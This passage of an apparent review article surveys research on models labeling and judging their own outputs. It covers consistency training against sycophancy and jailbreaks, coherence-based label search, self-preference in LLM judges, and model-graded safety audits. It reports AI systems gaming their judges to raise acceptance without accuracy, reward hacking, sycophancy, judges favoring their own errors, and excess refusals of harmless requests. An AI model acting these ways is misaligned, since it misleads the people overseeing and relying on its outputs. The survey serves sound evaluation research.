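Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use the model's own answer as a label for a narrower purpose. They take a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and wrap it in text that shouldn't affect the answer. The added text might be a user's preference for a wrong option or a jailbreak, which is a trick to get around a refusal. The model answers the clean prompt, and this answer $y$ becomes the target for the wrapped prompt:

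$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the model before training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. A second version of the method matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its outputs.

If the developer wants to know what the model would have answered without the added text, the model's clean answer is the right label. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on clean answers cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. Both versions of the training also reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

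The drawback was more refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. On two sets of such requests, the model trained on outputs answered 75.5% on average and the model trained on activations answered 88.3%. But jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time on average against the model trained on activations, compared with 5.7% against the model trained on outputs. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary training examples of harmless requests would fix the excess refusals, but they didn't test this.

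The clean answer can also be wrong, and then the training preserves the error. Suppose a model answers A to a clean question whose correct answer is B. Consistency training teaches it to keep answering A when a user disagrees, possibly even when the user correctly suggests B. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a model consistently unsafe. To prevent this in the jailbreak experiments, they kept only prompts where the model refused the clean request but complied with the wrapped one. People therefore judged that refusing was right, even though the model wrote the refusals.

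In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including both of those above. The activation version reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) by an average of 55.2 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 18.8 points. The output version increased sycophancy by 10.0 points on average, though in too few of the 20 runs to rule out chance.

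Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. This is plausible but not fully convincing, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

Some of their other results separate the effect of training on the model's own text from that of having the model improve or score it. Sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points) when the models trained on one unselected answer of their own per prompt. It rose by 7.8 points when they trained on their own revised drafts, and by 6.0 points when they trained on their own answers with their own scores attached. Selecting answers with an outside reward model also increased sycophancy, so another model's labels can favor agreeable answers too. The increase occurred mostly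 in models without assistant training. Across methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the raw Llama models and fell by 0.2 points in the versions trained as assistants.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that labels all the items in a dataset together. ICM relies on the idea that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness, and it searches for labels that fit together under one of them. Each item $x_i$ is a claim, such as that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct or that one response is better than another, and its label $y_i$ is true or false.

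The method scores a labeled dataset $D$ by two things. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big).$$

To compute one term, a program puts the other labeled items into the prompt as examples and records the probability that the model gives to this item's label. The second measure, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked as true. The overall score is

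$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance and usually starts at 50. The contradiction count rules out a trivial solution, because labels are also easy to predict when they are all the same. When Wen and colleagues removed it, the search almost always gave every item the same label in the task of comparing chatbot responses.

In one of their examples, the dataset has two pairs of claims. The first pair is "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its reverse, and the second is "hacking software tests is more harmless than writing correct code" and its reverse. A logically consistent labeling marks exactly one claim in each pair as true, which leaves four possible labelings. Favoring honesty in one pair and hacking in the other fits no obvious concept, so the labels predict each other badly. Favoring lying and hacking is also a regular pattern,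 but the word "harmless" in the claims makes it less probable to the model than favoring honesty and correct code.

Trying every labeling is impossible for thousands of items, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives a few items, typically eight, random labels and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another item, usually one related to items that already have labels, and gives it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
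3. It repairs any new contradictions by trying the consistent combinations and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. If the overall score has risen, it keeps the change. If the score has fallen by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and gradually falls.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. With the published settings, at the first step the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5, but by the thousandth step the chance is only 2%. The search can also return to an item and change its label. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

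Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources and tested them against benchmark labels:

| Task | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% (gold) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% (gold) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better chatbot response | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
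| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5% (gold) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People were right only 60% of the time on the blog task, so training on the model's own labels brought out an ability that training on human labels couldn't have developed well. The advantage over human labels on chatbot responses is less impressive, because the human training labels were rather noisy. They came from one annotator per item, while the test labels were the majority vote of four.

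ICM's labels also worked better as examples in a prompt than labels that were equally accurate but had randomly placed errors. Wilson and colleagues found the reverse in reinforcement learning, where errors that followed a pattern did more harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better, so even the wrong ones convey which concept the task involves.

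They also used a faster variant of the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and trained an assistant on those labels. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained on production-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the benchmark results.

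Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task that they expected to be impossible. They supposed that a user likes poems about the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one mentions the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. The model was told only to judge which poem is better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the poems or the instructions revealed the preference. The model may well judge poems consistently by a standard of its own, but the search has no way to replace that standard with the user's.

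### Simpler methods with similar results

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much of ICM's success doesn't require its search. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labeled ones. The randomly labeled examples apparently helped by making the task clear.

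The model did better with bootstrapping, in which it labels some items and then uses those labels as examples while labeling others. Combined with a rule against contradictions, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap. This supports the view that the model already had the knowledge and only needed the task presented clearly, but it also means that a model can easily do well on these benchmarks without labels.

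The advantage of gold labels returned with more data. When the training set grew from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, training on gold labels gained roughly 10 percentage points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases either gained nothing or collapsed to near-chance accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size, so it may behave differently.

They also found that the answer key leaked into the misconceptions task, because ICM's consistency rule used it to determine which claims had to receive the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule forced them to share a label. If the model correctly labeled one as false, it got the other three right automatically. The 90.9% in the table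 is therefore not a fully label-free result.

Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce ICM's results with its published code, even after confirming the settings with the original researchers. On chatbot responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 items.

### Stress tests

The benchmarks above have three convenient properties. Truth is the most noticeable difference between the items, true and false claims are roughly balanced, and every claim has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these properties.

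They tested bootstrapping, but not ICM. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that a simple form of bootstrapping approximately maximizes the coherence of a model's answers, and that ICM has a closely related objective. Bootstrapping's failures are therefore likely to affect ICM too, though this needs a direct test.

Canavan and colleagues also tested linear probes of the model's activations. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give confident, opposite scores to a statement and its negation. Another method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which such pairs differ most. Unlike these two methods, easy-to-hard probes use labels, but only for simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

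| Test | What failed, and by how much | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions, with a professor endorsing one at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy | Most lost under 5 points when the added feature was punctuation, and under 2 when it was verb tense |
| Political statements, labeled for factual truth | Labels matched political leaning better than truth | Combinations of PCA probes |
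| Online comments, labeled for sexual explicitness | Labels matched toxicity about as well or better | Bootstrapping |
| Computer commands, with 99% or 100% safe training examples | No AUROC above 0.75 | Easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B (0.87), but not on the 8B model (0.67) |
| Mathematics mixed with political opinions | Every method was about as confident on opinions as on mathematics | None |

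The political statements show most clearly how coherence can lead to the wrong concept. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and the model predicts each label with probability 0.95 if the labels mark left-wing statements, but only 0.80 if they mark true ones. Mutual predictability is then $1000 \ln 0.95 \approx -51$ for the political labels and $1000 \ln 0.80 \approx -223$ for the truth labels. If neither set contains contradictions, the political labels score much higher in the search, even though the prompt is about whether the statements are true.

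Imbalance had less consistent effects. Compared with a balanced training set, the CCS and PCA probes did much worse when every mathematics solution was correct but, to the surprise of Canavan and colleagues, equally well or better when every solution was incorrect. The computer commands are closer to real safety work, where a developer might have thousands of harmless examples and few or no attacks. Methods often failed on the commands even with balanced data, partly because features such as length stood out more than safety.

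A good method would give intermediate scores to political opinions, which have no correct answer, and save extreme scores for mathematics. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total spread in scores came from the mathematics items. The share would be 50% if both kinds of item had the same distribution of scores. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of more than 0.8. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same research, adds that bootstrapping ended up confidently labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

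If anything, these results overstate how well the unsupervised probes perform. An unsupervised probe finds a direction but not which end of it means "true", so the researchers chose the end that scored better, which requires an answer key.

### A judge that approves more wrong answers

A model that trains on its own verdicts can also learn to produce whatever its judge approves. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this on grade-school math problems, using an answer key that was kept out of training. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of research on self-improving AI, includes the study as an example.

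In each of two rounds, Zhou had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of 128 problems and judge them without an answer key, then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, so the inflated acceptance rate came from the judge's verdicts, not the training procedure.

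Other judges also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training. Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma 3 12B's rose from 76% to 92%. The model had therefore learned more than how to exploit a quirk of its own judge.

The size of the gap depends on how often the model is wrong. Write $a$ for accuracy, $f$ for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ for the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

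$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1 - a.$$

At an accuracy of 0.20, the gap can reach 0.80. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy that low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could reason, accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88 and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The headline result therefore shows what can happen on tasks that a model mostly gets wrong, and isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Even on such tasks, the inflation doesn't always occur. In a repetition with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

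Zhou also found that the same model judged much better when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could still see the answer it was judging, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the answer. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which seeing an answer biases the judge's own calculation toward it.

The judge's own answers were right 97% of the time, while the model being judged was held to about 20% accuracy. Extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement, because in the Gemma runs the judge that scored displayed answers could write only 256 tokens, while the one that solved the problem first could write 2,048 and was allowed to reason.

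When the model trained on verdicts from a judge that had solved each problem without seeing the answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. These better labels prevented the inflation, but the model's mathematical accuracy still didn't improve. The model also still produces the labels itself, so they are only as good as its solutions. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose among 16 candidate programs and compared their verdicts with software tests. Having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs an answer that a program can match, so it doesn't yet work for advice or summaries.

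### Drawing out knowledge or reinforcing a preference

Self-written labels can draw out only knowledge the model already has, and each method has further requirements. A judge must reach its own answer without being swayed by the one it is judging. Consistency training needs clean answers that are already good. A search for coherent labels needs an intended concept that fits the data better than any other, a training set that isn't too unbalanced, and questions that have answers.

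When these conditions fail, the model's labels may still be as coherent as correct ones. Training then reinforces whatever preference produced them, such as a preference for agreement, a political position or plausible solutions. Written principles narrow the choice of concept, but most methods in the stress tests followed the more salient concept even though the prompts stated the right one. Wen and colleagues accept that people would need to check whether a model interprets a principle as intended.

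Such a check has to include cases where the intended concept and the concepts likely to be mistaken for it would give different labels. For political statements, these are false left-wing claims and true right-wing ones. If every left-wing statement in the test set were true and every right-wing one false, labels for political leaning would get a perfect score for truth.

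## Models judging their own answers

A model often gives its own answers high scores, and sometimes those scores are accurate. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of models from the same family, higher than other evidence warrants. Researchers disagree about how strong it is, mostly because they compare the judge's scores with different evidence. Its strength matters for leaderboards and training, but judging can be circular even without self-preference, because a model tends to approve mistakes that it would have made itself.

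### What a high score for itself can mean

Suppose a judge approves 85% of its own answers and 60% of other models' answers. It may be favoring its own answers, or they may really be better. A tester with an answer key can rule out the second explanation by comparing only wrong answers. If the judge approves half of its own wrong answers and half of the other models', it is lenient to everyone. If it approves half of its own but only a fifth of the others', it is showing self-preference by favoring its own errors.

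Without an answer key, other judges can provide the comparison. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, ran nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial AI service for scientists. They removed the models' names from the results, and three judges scored each result from 0 to 10. Two of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models. Write $S$ for the average score that a judge gives itself and $O$ for the average it gives the other models. Write $S'$ and $O'$ for the averages that the other judges give to that same model and to the rest. The judge's calibration-adjusted self-preference is

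$$(S - O) - (S' - O').$$

The left bracket is how far the judge scores itself above the other models, and the right bracket is the same gap according to the other judges. The subtraction removes the effect of the judge's general strictness. It also removes the model's real advantage if the other judges measure that advantage correctly.

| Average score | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From the judge to itself | 7.90 | 7.26 |
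| From the judge to the other models | 5.06 | 6.11 |
| From the other judges to this model | 8.10 | 6.80 |
| From the other judges to the other models | 6.09 | 5.76 |
| Self-preference | +0.83 | +0.11 |

Compared with the other two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol scored itself slightly lower and the other models about a point lower. This gave it a relative advantage of 0.83, about twice its 0.42 lead over the second model on the leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Both of the other judges ranked Claude first, so GPT-5.6 Sol leads only because its own scores count.

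The estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference may be too low, because Sol could hardly mark down the weakest models, which already had scores near the bottom of the scale. Compared with the other judges, Sol scored the three strongest models from other companies 1.52 points lower on average, but itself only 0.21 points lower. Measured against those three models, its self-preference would rise to about 1.3 points. By the same measure, Sol gave GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company, an advantage of about 1.1 points.

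GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been right. The judges flagged exaggerated claims in 6% of their assessments of its work and 33% of their assessments of Claude's. A judge that penalizes exaggeration more heavily than the other judges do would get a positive number from the formula even if it didn't favor its own work. No human scored any of the results, so Brueckner and colleagues cannot distinguish a real difference in quality from favoritism. Doing so requires tasks with known answers.

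### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics problems, general-knowledge questions from MMLU and programming exercises, all of which a program could grade. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, because judges often favor an answer for its position.

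On questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, the strongest judges were usually correct when they chose their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer to a mathematics problem. Models that did better on the tasks also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

Chen and colleagues call it harmful self-preference when a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. On questions it got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B did this 86% of the time in mathematics, 73% on MMLU and 63% in programming. Stronger models generally had higher rates than weaker ones in mathematics and on MMLU, but they also had fewer wrong answers to prefer. For example, a judge that is wrong where its rival is right on 2% of questions, and picks its own answer on 86% of those, would make this error about twice in 100 comparisons. A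 weaker judge with rates of 20% and 50% would make it ten times.

The 86% is also an average that gives seven rivals equal weight, even though the weak ones supply few cases because they seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong. The rate was 100% against the five weakest but only 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small, the two that were most often right when Qwen was wrong.

These rates don't yet show that the judge favors its own answers. It couldn't solve these problems, so it might have picked wrong answers just as often if another model had written them.

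### Comparing with another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by replacing the judge's wrong answer with someone else's:

1. They took a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's.
2. They found another model whose answer to that question was also worse than the rival's.
3. They had the judge compare this other answer with the same rival's answer.
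4. They subtracted the probability that the judge voted for the other model's answer from the probability that it voted for its own.

For question $i$, write $p_i$ for the probability that the judge votes for its own answer and $q_i$ for the probability that it votes for the other model's answer, averaged over all suitable models if there are several. Over $n$ questions, the average difference is

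$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - q_i).$$

A judge that is merely confused by hard questions should have a difference of about zero. The researchers reran four earlier studies this way, including that of Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
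|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |

Gemma 2 27B seemed to favor itself in mathematics, but it voted for other models' wrong answers almost as often as for its own wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B judged its own wrong answers more harshly than those of other models. Overall, Roytburg and colleagues find that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds their baseline, and that about half of the earlier results lose statistical significance.

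This is a serious correction to the earlier studies, which had no such control. But the 10.4% comes from averaging the relative reductions across judges and tasks, which hides how much the remaining bias varies. A judge with a negative difference counts as a reduction of more than 100%, so judges that are harsh on themselves offset judges that favor themselves. On MMLU, the difference for Qwen2.5 models rises steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Developers usually choose large models as judges, so the average understates the problem for them.

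The control also has a weakness, because two wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are, and a strong judge's mistakes may be subtler than those of the models it is compared with. Roytburg and colleagues checked this in two ways, first by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then by using only models of similar ability. Both checks gave similar results, with more statistical noise. For open-ended tasks such as translation, however, other language models decided which answer was better, so those results aren't based on gold labels.

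### Grading one criterion at a time

Judges increasingly grade with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. Rubrics could limit favoritism, since the judge doesn't choose between its own output and a rival's. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges still favor their own outputs, using 12 models that both produced and judged outputs. In two of the paper's benchmarks, a program could check every criterion. In one of these, LiveCodeBench, the models wrote programs for 177 problems, and the judge had to decide whether each program passed each of 5,685 software tests.

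One study measured how often the judge marked a test as passed when the program had failed it. Self-preference is this rate for the judge's own programs divided by the average rate for programs by unrelated models.

| Judge | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
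| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and its ratio is so high partly because it rarely missed other models' errors. A low ratio doesn't mean that a judge is good. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio is close to 1, but it approved most failing programs regardless of which model wrote them. On the second benchmark, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, ratios ranged only from 0.98 to 1.47, and just two were clearly above 1.

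GPT-5 writes better programs than most of the other models, so its remaining errors may be harder to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared it with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Each estimate is based on 209 to 247 tests and has a wide confidence interval, but even the lowest interval starts at about 3. Difficulty explains some of the original ratio of 20, but not most of the bias.

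The ratio can't show whether GPT-5 recognizes and favors its own programs or repeats the mistakes it made when writing them. If GPT-5 misinterpreted a problem when it wrote a program, it may misinterpret the problem in the same way when it judges, and the program will look correct. Another model's program can fail the same test because of a different bug, which GPT-5 can still detect if it wouldn't have made that mistake itself.

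Reasoning before the verdict reduces these errors, but not necessarily self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that writing out some reasoning reduced how often Qwen2.5-32B picked its own wrong answer over a right one, from 71% to 56% in mathematics and from 50% to 30% in programming. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results with their baseline, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference when they reasoned. Pombal and colleagues found that changing Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default setting to low reasoning effort raised its accuracy as a judge of simple instructions from 84% to 92%. Its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56, though the confidence intervals for the two ratios overlap. These findings are compatible if reasoning helps a judge catch errors in general but helps less with its own.

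The evidence is weaker for criteria that require judgment. Pombal and colleagues had no answer key for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, so they used the majority vote of five judges. Compared with how each judge treated all the models, GPT-5 gave itself nearly 5 extra points out of 100, the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. Differences of this size can reorder a leaderboard, but they measure disagreement with other models, which may also be wrong.

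### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

A judge may also score an answer differently because it identifies the answer as its own. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. But programs that are easy to recognize may also differ in other ways, such as having more typical mistakes.

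*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated authorship from writing style. The researchers gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence story ideas, covering events, characters, settings and style. In each of 30 runs, a model picked the 20 ideas it found most useful. The models then judged these selections on a seven-point scale. Since the researchers had supplied all the sentences, a judge couldn't recognize its own wording.

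Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi K2.6's selections highly. The researchers then controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings. After these adjustments, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

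They then paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had rated about equally. They presented each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The label made a difference of 0.43 points on average, while the true author made no significant difference.

The judges responded very differently to the labels. The table shows how far each label moved a judge's scores from those it gave without labels.

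| Judge | Labeled as its own | Labeled as another model's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's, so a single correction would not suit every judge. In a smaller experiment with research proposals, the label "own" raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

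Chae and colleagues see the result without labels as support for the view that much reported self-preference is a measurement artifact. It does support this for matters of taste. But choosing among story ideas has no right answer, so the experiment couldn't reveal a judge that overlooks its own errors, as GPT-5 seems to do with programs. The effect of labels is more directly useful to developers, because a pipeline that has a model review "your previous answer" supplies such a label, and developers can easily remove it. Removing names isn't always enough, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol had no names to go by in *K-Bench*.

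### Why a fair judge still passes its own mistakes

Roytburg and colleagues' baseline is right for detecting favoritism, but it subtracts errors that still matter to anyone using the judge. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave another model's wrong answer 43% of its vote when the alternative was right. If the judge treated its own wrong answers the same way, its self-preference would be zero, but many of its verdicts would still be wrong.

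A judge model's wrong verdicts don't affect all the models it grades equally. Random errors average out over many questions, but a judge with a false belief approves every answer that relies on that belief, including its own.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied judges that had no opportunity for favoritism, because each judge only answered test questions and never saw another model's answers, name or writing style. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. The judges were the most accurate model from each company on the first leaderboard and the most accurate model with each underlying architecture on the second. They treated each judge's answers as the key, graded the other models against it, and compared the results with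 those models' true accuracy.

The judges still inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underestimated that of stronger ones. In some cases, they inflated models from the same company much more. Simple counting explains the pattern. When the judge and the model are both right, the model deservedly gets a point. It gets an undeserved point when both choose the same wrong answer, and it loses a point it deserves when it is right and the judge is wrong. The error in its score is therefore

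$$\text{score} - \text{accuracy} = \Pr(\text{same wrong answer}) - \Pr(\text{model right, judge wrong}).$$

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades three other models against its own answers. The following numbers are invented but add up as the formula requires:

| Model | Truly correct | Same wrong answer as the judge | Right where the judge is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
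| Weaker, from another company | 60 | 9 | 5 | 64 |
| Weaker, from the same company | 60 | 14 | 3 | 71 |
| Stronger, from another company | 90 | 5 | 12 | 83 |
| The judge itself | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

The two weaker models are equally accurate, but the one related to the judge scores 7 points higher because it shares more of the judge's mistakes. The strongest model scores 7 points below its true accuracy. This puts it 17 points behind the judge, although it is actually 10 points more accurate.

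A judge that reads other models' answers can do better than this if it recognizes right answers it couldn't produce, or worse if the answers it reads sway it, as in Zhou's experiment. Zhou's remedy is to have the judge solve the problem first. That is close to the setup of Kim and colleagues, and it leaves the judge's own mistakes in the answer key.

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error separately for each pair of judge and model, using questions with known answers. One correction per judge isn't enough, because in the example the same judge overestimates one model by 11 points and underestimates another by 7. A judge from another company may reduce the problem, but only to the extent that its errors differ from the model's.

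### When the system already contains the judge

Developers also use judges inside their products. A search engine may have a language model rerank its results, and a chatbot may draft several answers and show only one that a judge approves. A tester who then scores the product with the same judge won't see the answers that the judge would reject, because the product has already removed them.

Suppose a chatbot is right half the time. As before, write $a$ for its accuracy, $f$ for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ for the share of right answers that it rejects. With $a = 0.5$, $f = 0.4$ and $m = 0.1$, the judge approves 65% of the drafts. If the chatbot keeps drafting until the judge approves an answer, its accuracy becomes

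$$\frac{a(1-m)}{a(1-m) + (1-a)f} = \frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.20} = 0.69.$$

This assumes that the judge accepts right and wrong drafts at the same rates on every question.

| System | True accuracy | Score from the same judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without the filter | 50% | 65% |
| Chatbot with the filter | 69% | 100% |
| Better chatbot with no filter | 80% | 80% |

The filter raises the chatbot's accuracy by 19 points, but the judge's scores show a gain of 35 points and rank the filtered chatbot above a better one. If the judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the filter would leave the chatbot's accuracy at 50%, but the filtered chatbot would still score 100%. In practice, a judge's verdicts vary between runs, so the score would fall a little short of 100%. Giving the tester's judge a different prompt would lower the score further, but any falsehoods the underlying model has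 learned would still affect both the filter and the test.

Dietz's BM25 example is the same situation in search, but with a language model the tester may not know that the product uses the same judge. The developer and the tester can easily pick the same judge by accident if both choose the best model available.

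## Safety evaluations in which a developer's models grade one another

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it will deceive users, help with crimes or sabotage the developer's work. These behaviors have no answer key, and the tests produce more text than people can read, so language models do much of the grading. Anthropic documents this practice in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The grader is usually an earlier version of Claude, and in at least one case it was the model under test.

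### How Petri works

Petri is a testing tool that Anthropic released as open-source software. It is a smaller public version of the audit that the company runs on its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how such an audit works:

1. Researchers write a short description of a situation to explore, such as an employer that is knowingly contaminating a public water supply.
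2. One model, the auditor, acts out the situation with the target, which is the model under test. The auditor writes the user's messages, invents the results of the target's tools, and can rewind the conversation to try something else.
3. Another model, the scorer, reads the transcript and rates the target on qualities such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse.
4. A program averages the ratings over all the transcripts.

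Anthropic chooses the situations and the grading criteria, but a model decides whether the target misbehaved.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with about 2,400 investigations covering roughly 770 situations. A version of Claude Opus 4.5 without harmlessness training both conducted and scored them. Anthropic had begun shaping Opus 4.6's behavior by training it on reasoning from earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 wrongly treats some behavior as acceptable, Opus 4.6 may have learned to do the same, and the scorer would then rate that behavior as fine.

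An average score can also hide whether a model's misbehavior is severe or merely frequent. Anthropic gives the example of one model that provides detailed help with chemical weapons 25% of the time and another that always helps sabotage a friend's birthday party. Both could get a similar middling score for cooperation with misuse, so the company also publishes charts that separate severity from frequency.

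### The model under test as engineer and judge

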